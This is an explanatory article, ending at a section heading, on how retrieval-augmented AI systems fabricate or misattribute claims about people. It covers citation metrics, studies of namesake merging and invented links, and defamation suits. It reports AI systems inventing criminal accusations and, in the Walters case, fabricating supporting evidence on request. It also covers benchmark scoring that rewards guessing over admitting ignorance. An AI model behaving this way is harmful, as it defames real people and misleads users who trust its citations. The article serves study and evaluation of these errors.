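# Misattributed and fabricated claims about people in retrieval-augmented AI systems

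## How retrieval-augmented systems use sources, and what support means

In a retrieval-augmented system, a search fetches documents for a question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. Search engines that print a written summary above their links work this way, as do chatbots that browse the web and office assistants that answer from a company's files. In its guide for website owners, Google names retrieval-augmented generation as one of the techniques behind AI Overviews and AI Mode, the search features that answer in prose. These systems are appealing because the model can use documents more recent than its training, and readers can check an answer by following its citations.

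Such a system can still make false statements about people, either by fabricating content that comes from none of the fetched documents or by misattributing content from a document to the wrong person. If a fine is fabricated, a reader who checks the cited page won't find it there. A misattributed conviction will be on the page, along with the year and quite possibly the person's name, so the reader has to notice that the conviction is someone else's.

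### From a question to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short passages and stores them in an index. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used passages of 100 words, partly because people can check a short passage more easily and partly because more of them fit into the model's input. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval* documentation is 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with an overlap of 400 between neighbouring passages, so nearly all of a long text is stored twice. A passage from the middle of an article may open with "she" or "the detective" while the person's name is in the passage before it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, put the page title at the start of every passage, which should help when the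 page is a biography but help less when it is a court report about six people.

The system then searches for relevant passages. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A semantic search converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers (embeddings) and ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the question's. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores zero on shared words and highest on meaning, while a sentence about eating a moon cake scores highest on shared words. OpenAI's *file search* tool runs both kinds of search. It also rewrites the question, splits a complicated one into several searches, and reranks the results before the model writes its answer. In the experiment by Wallat and colleagues, a keyword search fetched 30 passages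 per question, a second model reranked them, and the language model received the best five.

All these scores measure how close a passage is to a question, but not whether two passages are about the same person. Suppose a user asks who Ana Ruiz is, and the search returns the two passages below. The people and texts are invented.

> **Passage 1.** Detective Ana Ruiz gathered the evidence against Paul Stein, whom a court convicted of fraud in 2019.
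>
> **Passage 2.** Ana Ruiz, a pastry chef, opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021.

The detective and the pastry chef are different women with the same name, but neither passage makes that clear. Both passages match the question, so a search that returns both has worked as intended.

The system now assembles the model's input. Gao and colleagues put an instruction first, then the passages, each with a number and a title, then the question. The model writes its answer and cites passages by number after each sentence. Commercial interfaces return more structured output. With Anthropic's *Citations* feature, software splits the documents into sentences, and the answer comes back in blocks, each of which can hold a claim and the exact sentences the model cites for it. Google's developer interface links a span of characters in the answer to a web address.

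Some systems add citations after the answer is written. Gao and colleagues also tried a set-up in which the model answered without any documents, and a search then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Google explains in an earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, that its models identify more supporting pages while a response is being generated, so a link beside an answer doesn't prove that the text came from that page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied ten models in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* and found that, depending on the model, 3 to 13 percent of the cited web addresses had probably never existed.

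Besides the retrieved passages, the model can use what it learned in training from a great deal of text, some of it about named people. With Google's interface, the model determines whether a search would help, so an answer may rest on training alone. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) points out that a model can produce identical text whether it took the information from a document or recalled it.

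### Four answers about Ana Ruiz

A claim is one checkable statement in an answer, including whom it is about. It is easy to lose track of the subject when a citation is attached to a single word. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer about penguins in which a citation is attached to "tallest", while the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. In an answer about people, the citation may be attached to "convicted" while the name appears two sentences earlier. One sentence can also contain several claims. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) acknowledge this in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, but they and many others score whole sentences for convenience.

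Here are four claims that a system might produce from the two passages.

| Claim in the answer | Kind | Relation to the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Detective Ana Ruiz gathered the evidence against Paul Stein. | Supported | Passage 1 establishes it. |
| A court fined Ana Ruiz in 2020. | Fabrication | No fine appears in either passage. |
| A court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud in 2019. | Role error | The conviction in passage 1 is Stein's. |
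| Detective Ana Ruiz opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021. | Same-name merging | The shop in passage 2 is the pastry chef's. |

A role error attributes one person's act, words or fate to another person in the same source. Same-name merging combines facts about two people who have the same or a similar name. Both are misattributions because they attach genuine content to the wrong person.

Researchers mostly use "attribution" for the link between a statement and its source, so "misattribution" can mean a wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, use "misattribute" this way for a search agent that cites a passage it did not use. From here on, "misattribution" means only assigning a fact to the wrong person. If an answer correctly reports that Detective Ruiz gathered the evidence but cites passage 2 for it, the citation is wrong but there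 is no misattribution.

### When a passage supports a claim

A source passage supports a claim when the passage, properly read, establishes the claim about the very person the claim concerns. The best-known attempt to make "properly read" exact comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, whose standard has the name "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement meets it under four conditions:

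1. The system supplies, along with the statement, specific parts of some body of text, such as a paragraph of Wikipedia.
2. The statement is interpretable in its context.
3. Its meaning in that context amounts to a declarative sentence that can stand alone, which rules out questions.
4. An ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the source text and s is the stand-alone sentence.

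Rashkin and colleagues' running example is a conversation about the musician George Harrison. The user asks how old he was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25 years old. Checking that answer requires context from the conversation, so the claim to test is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph doesn't state his age, but it gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, so the reader can calculate it. Support therefore allows for inference, as long as the conclusion follows necessarily from the text. They still list this as a challenging case, because the paragraph contains the phrase "his debut solo album" and the reader must judge whose album that is.

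Because of the second condition, raters first see the answer and the conversation without the source, and judge whether they understand everything in the answer. They see the source only if they understand it all, and then judge whether it supports all of the information in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because raters who can see it tend to forgive a vague answer and fill the gaps from the source.

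For claims about people, the first stage catches ambiguous pronouns better than shared names. If an answer mentions both women and continues "She opened a pastry shop in Leeds," a rater should reject that sentence at the first stage, since "she" could be either. But "Ana Ruiz opened a pastry shop in Leeds" looks complete, so a rater who has never heard of a second Ana Ruiz has no reason to reject it and will go on to the second stage without noticing the ambiguity.

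### Checkers, citation recall and citation precision

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most evaluation relies on a checker, a model that classifies whether a passage supports a claim. One type of checker is an entailment model, a classifier trained on labelled pairs of texts. It takes the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. A premise entails a hypothesis if a careful reader who accepts the premise would also accept the hypothesis. The other type is a general language model prompted to classify whether the passage supports the claim.

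Both differ from simpler scores that only compare wording, and the role error shows why the difference matters. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of word overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together. Passage 1 has 17 distinct words. The true claim "Detective Ana Ruiz gathered the evidence against Paul Stein" has nine, all of them in the passage, so it scores 9/17, or 0.53. The libel "A court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud in 2019" also has nine, all of them in the passage, so it gets the same score and is rated equally on topic. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, warn against treating a score for whether a passage is on topic as a score for whether it supports a statement.

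With a judge of support in hand, human or automatic, an evaluator can grade a whole answer. Liu and colleagues defined the two usual measures for a study in which people did the judging:

- **Citation recall** = statements that their cited passages fully support ÷ all statements that need a source
- **Citation precision** = citations that contribute to supporting their statement ÷ all citations

On this view, nearly every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, needs a source, but an offer such as "Would you like to learn more?" does not.

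Gao and colleagues defined citation recall and precision so that a program can compute them. They use an entailment model whose output, φ(premise, hypothesis), is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Let s be a statement and C all the passages it cites, joined end to end. The statement has recall 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1, and recall 0 otherwise. A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and the remaining citations still entail s. A citation has precision 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and precision 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

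Take an answer of three sentences:

- "Detective Ana Ruiz gathered the evidence against Paul Stein" cites passage 1.
- "Pastry chef Ana Ruiz opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021" cites passages 1 and 2.
- "A court fined Ana Ruiz in 2020" cites passage 1.

The cited passages support the first two sentences but not the third, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67 percent. Of the four citations, passage 1 on the first sentence and passage 2 on the second count toward precision. The other two don't, because citing passage 1 on the second sentence adds nothing and the citation on the third sentence doesn't support it. Citation precision is therefore 2/4, or 50 percent.

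Suppose the answer contains the role error "A court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud in 2019" instead of the invented fine, with the same citation. Recall stays at 67 percent and precision at 50 percent, because the formulas count failures without recording their type. The checker's mistakes also affect the scores. If it wrongly accepts the role error, recall rises to 100 percent and precision to 75 percent, even though the answer falsely says that Ruiz, a detective, was convicted of fraud.

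Joining the cited passages before checking them can also let misattributed claims through. There is good reason to join them, since a sentence may combine facts from two pages, neither of which suffices alone, and a system that cites both deserves credit for both. But suppose a system writes "Detective Ana Ruiz opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021" and cites both passages. The checker receives a single text that mentions both "Detective Ana Ruiz" and "Ana Ruiz, a pastry chef". Whether that text entails the claim depends on whether the two mentions refer to the same woman, and φ does not test that separately.

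### Truth, support and faithfulness

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If the reporter who wrote passage 1 got the name wrong and another officer gathered the evidence, the passage still supports the first answer in the table, but that answer is false. If a court really did fine the detective in 2020, the second answer is true, but neither passage supports it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their standard. They take the source as given and leave its reliability to other measures.

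Citation faithfulness, a third property, concerns how the model produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. To keep faithfulness separate from support, from here on we use the term only for the causal condition, meaning that the model used the cited passage to produce the claim rather than adding the citation afterwards. A role error can then be faithful but unsupported, because the model may well have drawn the fraud conviction from passage 1 before wrongly attributing it to the detective. A claim can also be true and supported by the cited passage even though the citation is unfaithful. For example, if Stein's trial was famous, the model may have written the first answer from its training and attached passage 1 because it matched.

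An entailment model tests whether a source could support a claim, but as van Dort and Heuss observe, it cannot detect whether the claim came from that source. Finding out requires an intervention, such as adding a few words of the model's own answer to another passage. When Khan and Bhuyan did this with a small model on three Wikipedia-based question sets, between 9 and 15 percent of its citations moved to the altered passage. Van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of another small model and concluded that its citing depends heavily on matching names between the document and the question. If the input included passages about two women named Ana Ruiz, the name alone would match both passages equally well.

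## Fabrication: claims with no source behind them

The invented fine in the previous section was easy to classify because there were only two short passages to read. A working system may give its model dozens of passages, and the model may cite a different passage from the one a claim came from. An evaluator has to search all of them before calling a claim a fabrication.

### The tracing test

To test whether a claim is fabricated, a reader first removes the person's name, so "A court fined Ana Ruiz in 2020" becomes "a court fined someone in 2020." The reader then checks every source passage, cited or not, for that content in any wording and about any person. If no passage states or implies it, the claim is a fabrication.

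Fabrication can be distinguished from misattribution by removing the name from a claim and checking whether any passage the model received supports the rest. For example, "A court convicted Ana Ruiz of fraud in 2019" becomes "a court convicted someone of fraud in 2019." Passage 1 contains that claim about Paul Stein, so the error is misattribution. This test requires a log of what the model received, because the system may have fetched pages that the finished answer doesn't link to.

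A system can invent a fact about a person. It can also invent a source, such as a web address that leads nowhere or the title of an article that doesn't exist, and attach it to a true or false claim. Some claims are correct but have no support in the retrieved passages. Suppose the passages about Albert Einstein cover only his physics, and the answer adds his date of birth. The model probably has the date right, because it appears in a great many of its training texts.

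If a system gives Einstein's date of birth and no retrieved passage contains it, the claim is unsupported, though it may be true. Even a correct date counts as a fabrication here, because the definition concerns where the content came from. To measure how often a system says false things about people, an evaluator has to check the fabricated claims against outside records and count the false ones separately.

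### Why a model guesses

If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, the model could write that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, try to explain why models so often invent an answer instead. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, also gave three different incorrect titles for his dissertation.

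Kalai and colleagues' argument has two stages. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They assume, generously, that this text contains no errors. A model can learn things that follow patterns, such as spelling, but it can't infer a person's birthday it hasn't seen, because birthdays follow no pattern.

To turn this into a bound, they use the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The test set is half valid statements and half errors. They then prove that

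error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text at that threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and |V|/|E| is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For a birthday that the training text never mentions, the classifier can do no better than chance, so it misclassifies about half the statements. Doubling that rate gives about one, so nearly every such date the model states will be wrong.

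The share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training text approximates the chance of encountering one that never appeared there. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. By this reasoning, the model is more likely to get the birthday wrong for someone whose dates appear only in an obituary than for a celebrity.

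The second stage explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better even when p is tiny. Developers choose and tune their models by such scores. If a wrong answer loses L points instead, a guess scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, and a penalty of three points above 75 percent.

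In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a simple precaution against errors appears worthwhile. Four models each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstained when their two answers disagreed. The precaution lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 percent, but the model's scores imply that its wrong answers also fell, from about 28 to about 9 percent. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would therefore reject the precaution, even though it removed about two thirds of the errors. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

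The main objection is that a model may give a wrong date either because the scoring taught it to bluff or because it can't tell that it doesn't know. In the second case, new scoring rules would help much less. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate them empirically. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable ones, so that the model knows about equally little in both cases but the honest answer differs.

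Training experiments suggest that incentives matter. In *KARL* (2026), a study of training models to abstain, rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention and left many errors. But a fixed penalty for errors often drove models to abstain on every question, so this remedy is harder to apply than it sounds. The incentive to guess is also weaker for open questions, which include most questions about people. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a random guess always beats abstaining on a multiple-choice test, but guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some information to go on.

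### Links to pages that never existed

Kalai and colleagues concede that facts seen only once don't explain invented references, because a published work usually appears in several places, such as its author's website and other people's bibliographies. They suggest instead that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A system with web search shouldn't have to rely on what the network has stored, since it can copy the address of a page it has just fetched, but Rao and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen.

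They extracted the web addresses from ten models' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, then requested each page. If the request failed, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date and as hallucinated if it had none. Two of the ten models were deep research agents, products that run many searches and write a long report. The table gives the results for five of the models.

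| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7 against 4.8 percent. That conclusion depends heavily on Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than the average for ordinary search. The data on stale links are more informative. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, as one would expect if the models made up their dead links rather than taking them from an out-of-date search index, although each of the four produced only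 300 to 400 links.

The archive is incomplete, so a page that existed but that nobody archived counts as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they didn't count pages as dead if they blocked automated visitors. But nearly all of those pages turned out to be live, so the true rates could also be somewhat lower than reported.

In a correction experiment, Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks it up in a web archive. The models could call it while answering 435 questions and replace any link that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, mostly because of paywalls, blocking and timeouts. When the researchers opened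 a sample of 600 of these in a browser, 11 percent were dead. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links didn't work.

### Two lawsuits over invented accusations

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a news site about gun rights, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, a gun-rights group. The following account comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which is one party's version, though it draws on chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

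Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only a link. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access, which was true of that version. When he entered the link again, it produced a summary anyway, about a treasurer who had embezzled the foundation's money. On the next attempt it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT supplied one. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters or embezzlement.

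The model couldn't read the link in the second conversation, so it had no source passage, and everything it wrote about the complaint fails the tracing test. The contrast with the first conversation is suggestive, but this is a single case, and the error didn't recur when Riehl and Walters entered the same words the next day. The paragraph ChatGPT supplied on request also shows that asking a model for its evidence doesn't verify its claims, because it can invent the evidence too.

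Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025, when a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It found neither negligence nor "actual malice," meaning knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual damages. Riehl had established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

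In *Starbuck v. Google*, filed in Delaware in October 2025, the filmmaker and activist Robert Starbuck sued over 22 statements that he attributes to Google's AI products. They include claims that he had a 2001 conviction for assault, that several women had accused him of sexual assault, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. He alleges that the accusations and the sources the systems gave for them were all invented, and he says that other people saw the accusations.

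On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At that stage, a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations and decide only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. Adams wrote that the opinion does not convey agreement that the allegations are true. Google had relied on the Walters decision, but the Georgia court reached that decision after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and believed. The Delaware case has no such evidence yet.

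The opinion doesn't establish which documents, if any, Google's systems retrieved. If one was a news report about another man's assault conviction, the assault claim would be a misattribution, but only the system's logs could show that. The complaint also relies on a chatbot's supposed admission that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck. Judge Adams allowed this allegation because it might be true. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, rightly treats such admissions as red herrings, because a model that makes up convictions could also make up the number of users.

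### Why fabrications are comparatively easy to check

A program can test whether a link works without understanding the answer, and even a crude comparison of wording can catch some fabricated claims. "A court fined Ana Ruiz in 2020" has seven distinct words, five of which occur in passage 1, giving a Jaccard similarity of 5/19, or 0.26. That is half the score of the true claim about the detective. The other two words, "fined" and "2020," are the substance of the accusation and appear in neither passage. A checker that compares meaning has an even simpler task, because it can flag the claim without working out which Ana Ruiz the answer is about.

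A flagged claim may still be correct and come from the model's training data, and a link that opens may lead to a page about something else. Invented details can also match real ones. The case number that ChatGPT gave Riehl belonged to a real lawsuit, so a program that checked only whether the number existed would have passed it. Riehl looked the number up and found an unrelated case. He also searched for reports of the embezzlement and found none, then called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up.

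## Merging two people who share a name

Searching the source passages exposes a fabrication, but it can miss same-name merging, which combines facts about two people who share a name. For example, an answer built from the two passages about Ana Ruiz might read, "Detective Ana Ruiz gathered the evidence against Paul Stein. In 2021 she opened a pastry shop in Leeds." Passage 1 mentions the evidence and passage 2 mentions the shop, each next to the name Ana Ruiz. The only error is the implication that the same woman did both.

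An answer merges two people when a reader would take facts about both to be about one person. If a user means Ana Ruiz the detective and gets a correct account of Ana Ruiz the pastry chef, the answer is about the wrong person, but it doesn't merge the two or misattribute anything.

### Two Battles and a fiddler

Jeffery Battle of Laurel, Maryland, sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer. He alleged that its search engine Bing and its chatbot Copilot conflated him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a "convicted terrorist" whose first name is spelled differently. The complaint describes the plaintiff as an Air Force veteran who runs The Aerospace Professor Company and is an adjunct professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, according to a summary in the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024). Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the Portland Seven, a group of US citizens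 who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, according to Knowing Machines.

The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) does not decide whether that was libel. The court found that Battle had accepted an arbitration clause in the terms of his Microsoft account, so it sent the dispute to arbitration and paused the case.

In Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh compares Bing's text with an ordinary search. Someone who got only a list of links might see one story about Jeffrey and another about Jeffery and realise that these are two men. A written summary removes the separation between the stories, which was the reader's main clue. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), on Volokh's blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes the merging of unrelated documents about similarly named people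 from both outright hallucination and summaries that overstate what a document alleges.

The same kind of error led the Sipekne'katik First Nation to cancel a December 19, 2025 concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, after confronting him with a Google AI Overview. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports that the overview falsely stated that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, among other crimes, and was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologised to him. MacIsaac said he had learned that the material came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name.

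Reports differ on how much of the name the two men share. According to Futurism's *Fiddled With It*, the other man has the same name as the musician. The Canadian Press mentions only the last name, as does National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), which places the man in Newfoundland. If only the surname matched, comparing full names could have prevented the error, provided the passage contained a full name. News reports tend to give the full name once and then use the surname, so a short passage from the middle of a court report might contain only "MacIsaac". Only Google's logs could show whether that happened here.

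MacIsaac sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing among other things that the overview was defectively designed. He had told reporters in December that Google had apologised, but in his statement of claim, as CKOM quotes it, he denies this. Google responded publicly in general terms, saying it uses cases in which its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve its systems. By May, according to the National Post, a search for the Newfoundland man's offences returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. MacIsaac ended the suit on July 29 without giving a reason, and Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, notes that no court had tested his claims. The explanation of the error therefore rests on his account and on press reports, though nobody seems to have offered a competing one.

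AI systems can also confuse one company with another. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court found that AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, a ruling that Google disputes. The false link alone doesn't establish that the system confused the publishers with another firm. It did, as happened to Battle, if a page in the model's input described another firm's scams; otherwise, it fabricated the accusation.

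### Questions with several right answers

Lawsuits show that merging happens, but not how often models detect that their sources describe different people with the same name. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, built the WhoQA test to measure this. They grouped Wikipedia entries that share a name and asked about a property that all the entries have. In their example, "What is George Washington's occupation?", the name belongs to a US president who was also a military officer, to an inventor and to a jazz trombonist.

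The model receives one 256-token extract from the relevant article for each namesake. Two annotators checked that the extracts contain the answers, which left 5,152 questions covering 13 properties. Each question has two to eight different answers, with an average of 3.25. Some questions are about works that share a title instead of people who share a name, such as who wrote a book or performed a song.

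Pham and colleagues gave the questions to 11 models in three settings. In the first, the model saw one extract at a time. In the second, it saw all of them without a warning. In the third, it also saw worked examples in which documents conflict. A response counted as correct only if it included all the expected answers. These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | One extract | All extracts | All extracts, with examples |
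|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.2 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.9 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9 | 28.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 95.5 | 9.9 | 51.9 |

The first column shows that the extracts are easy to read, so the drop in the second comes from putting namesakes side by side, though part of it may come from the prompt. The instruction to "give short answer only" made a single occupation look like the expected reply. Besides showing conflicts, the third setting added instructions to think step by step and return a list, so the improvement can't all be credited to the warning.

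The low scores also reflect very different behaviour. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 responses per model in which the model had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had declined to answer in 99 percent of them, often because it had detected several people with the same name and needed the user to specify which one. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8 percent, and often picked one namesake and ignored the rest. Pham and colleagues consider GPT-3.5's reply safe but of little direct benefit, because the user must then read all the documents.

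When a question is about a private person's criminal record, though, it is better for the system to ask which person the user means, because a wrong guess could attribute a stranger's conviction to that person.

WhoQA's scoring rule can also count an answer as correct when it merges different people. "George Washington was a president, a military officer, an inventor and a jazz trombonist" would count because it contains every expected answer, although it describes a man who never existed. The rule measures whether a model reports what all the documents contain. To find out whether the model keeps the people apart, an evaluator has to check how the answer combines the facts.

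### Why scoring claims one by one misses the error

Evaluators usually split a long answer into claims and check each one separately. That is sensible, since a biography may contain twenty correct facts and one wrong one. But the step from the separate verdicts to a verdict on the whole answer depends on an argument:

1. The sources support each claim in the answer.
2. If the sources support each claim, they support the answer as a whole.
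3. Therefore the sources support the answer as a whole.

The second premise fails when two people share a name. "Someone named Ana Ruiz gathered the evidence" and "someone named Ana Ruiz opened a pastry shop" can both be true even if nobody did both. A reader of the merged answer comes away believing that one person did both, which nobody checked.

One could reply that the first premise is the false one. The answer's second sentence is about the detective, and no passage establishes that the detective opened a shop, so the claim does not meet the definition of support. This is correct as long as the claim still identifies its subject as the detective. If a program shortens it to "Ana Ruiz opened a pastry shop in Leeds in 2021", it no longer specifies which Ana Ruiz, and passage 2 seems to support it. An evaluator can either add the person's identity back to each claim before checking it or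 check the claims about one person together.

FActScore, a widely used measure that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, does neither. It splits an answer y into a list A of atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checks them against a knowledge source C, such as Wikipedia:

FActScore(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) ÷ (number of facts in A)

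All of C is available to support each fact, so the swimmer's page can support one fact and the football coach's page the next.

This happened with Dick Hanley, the main example in Chiang and Lee's *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024). They asked Llama 2 13B for his biography, and it wrote that Hanley was born on February 19, 1936, swam for the University of Michigan, won an Olympic medal and died on December 16, 1970, at Stanford University Hospital. The swimmer was born in 1936 but lived until 2022. The man who died in 1970 was a football coach of the same name, born in 1894. Wikipedia supports every fact in the generated biography, so the biography's FActScore is 100 percent.

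### Five hundred ambiguous names

Chiang and Lee tested how often models merge different people into one, using 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people who share a name. Each name in this dataset, AmbigBio, belongs to an average of 4.6 people. For each name, a search retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and a model had to write a biography with citations using only those passages. The passages kept their titles, some of which include a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the models often had the clue they needed to tell the people apart.

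The five models were two sizes of Llama 2, Vicuna 7B, Tulu 2 13B and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Three freelance fact-checkers rated 100 biographies from each of three models. They checked the facts and counted how many people a reader without outside knowledge would think a paragraph described, and how many it actually described. D-FActScore is Chiang and Lee's corrected measure.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader sees | People described |
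|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's paragraphs nearly always read as the life of one person, although they contained facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made clear that there were two. Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore, which corrects for merging people. Chiang and Lee read the paragraphs and found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages. Copying helps a model avoid unsupported facts, but it does not help it separate people who share a name.

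An automatic version of the measure, run on all 500 names, gave smaller gaps of 8.6 points for the 13B Llama, 8.4 for the 70B one, 5.7 for Tulu, 2.3 for Vicuna and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The abstract gives a gap of more than 10 percent for the four open models, but only the smaller Llama reaches that in the results. The 70B Llama, though five times larger, scored less than half a point better than the 13B one on D-FActScore in this run. Showing the models examples with ambiguous names didn't clearly help either, perhaps because the sample answers described only one person and didn't show how to separate two.

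When several namesakes appeared in the passages and a model wrote about just one, it chose the most famous, measured by Wikipedia page views, in only 45 to 55 percent of cases. By contrast, Pham and colleagues give an example of a model that favours the president over the other George Washingtons. The two findings are compatible if fame matters only when one namesake is far more famous than the others, as the president is.

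Chiang and Lee tested models from 2023, and the newest model Pham and colleagues tested was Llama 3, from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models merge people. ChatGPT's lead suggests that better models are better at telling namesakes apart. But the MacIsaac overview shows that a major product still made this error in December 2025. The flaw in FActScore follows from its formula, so it doesn't depend on the model.

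Chiang and Lee point out that citation recall has the same flaw, since it also checks statements one at a time. The flaw had little visible effect in their experiment, because citation recall ranged from 55 to 73 percent across the five models, too low to make the biographies look well supported. The danger grows as models cite better, because a biography that merges two people would get perfect recall if its citations supported every statement.

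### Checking claims about one person together

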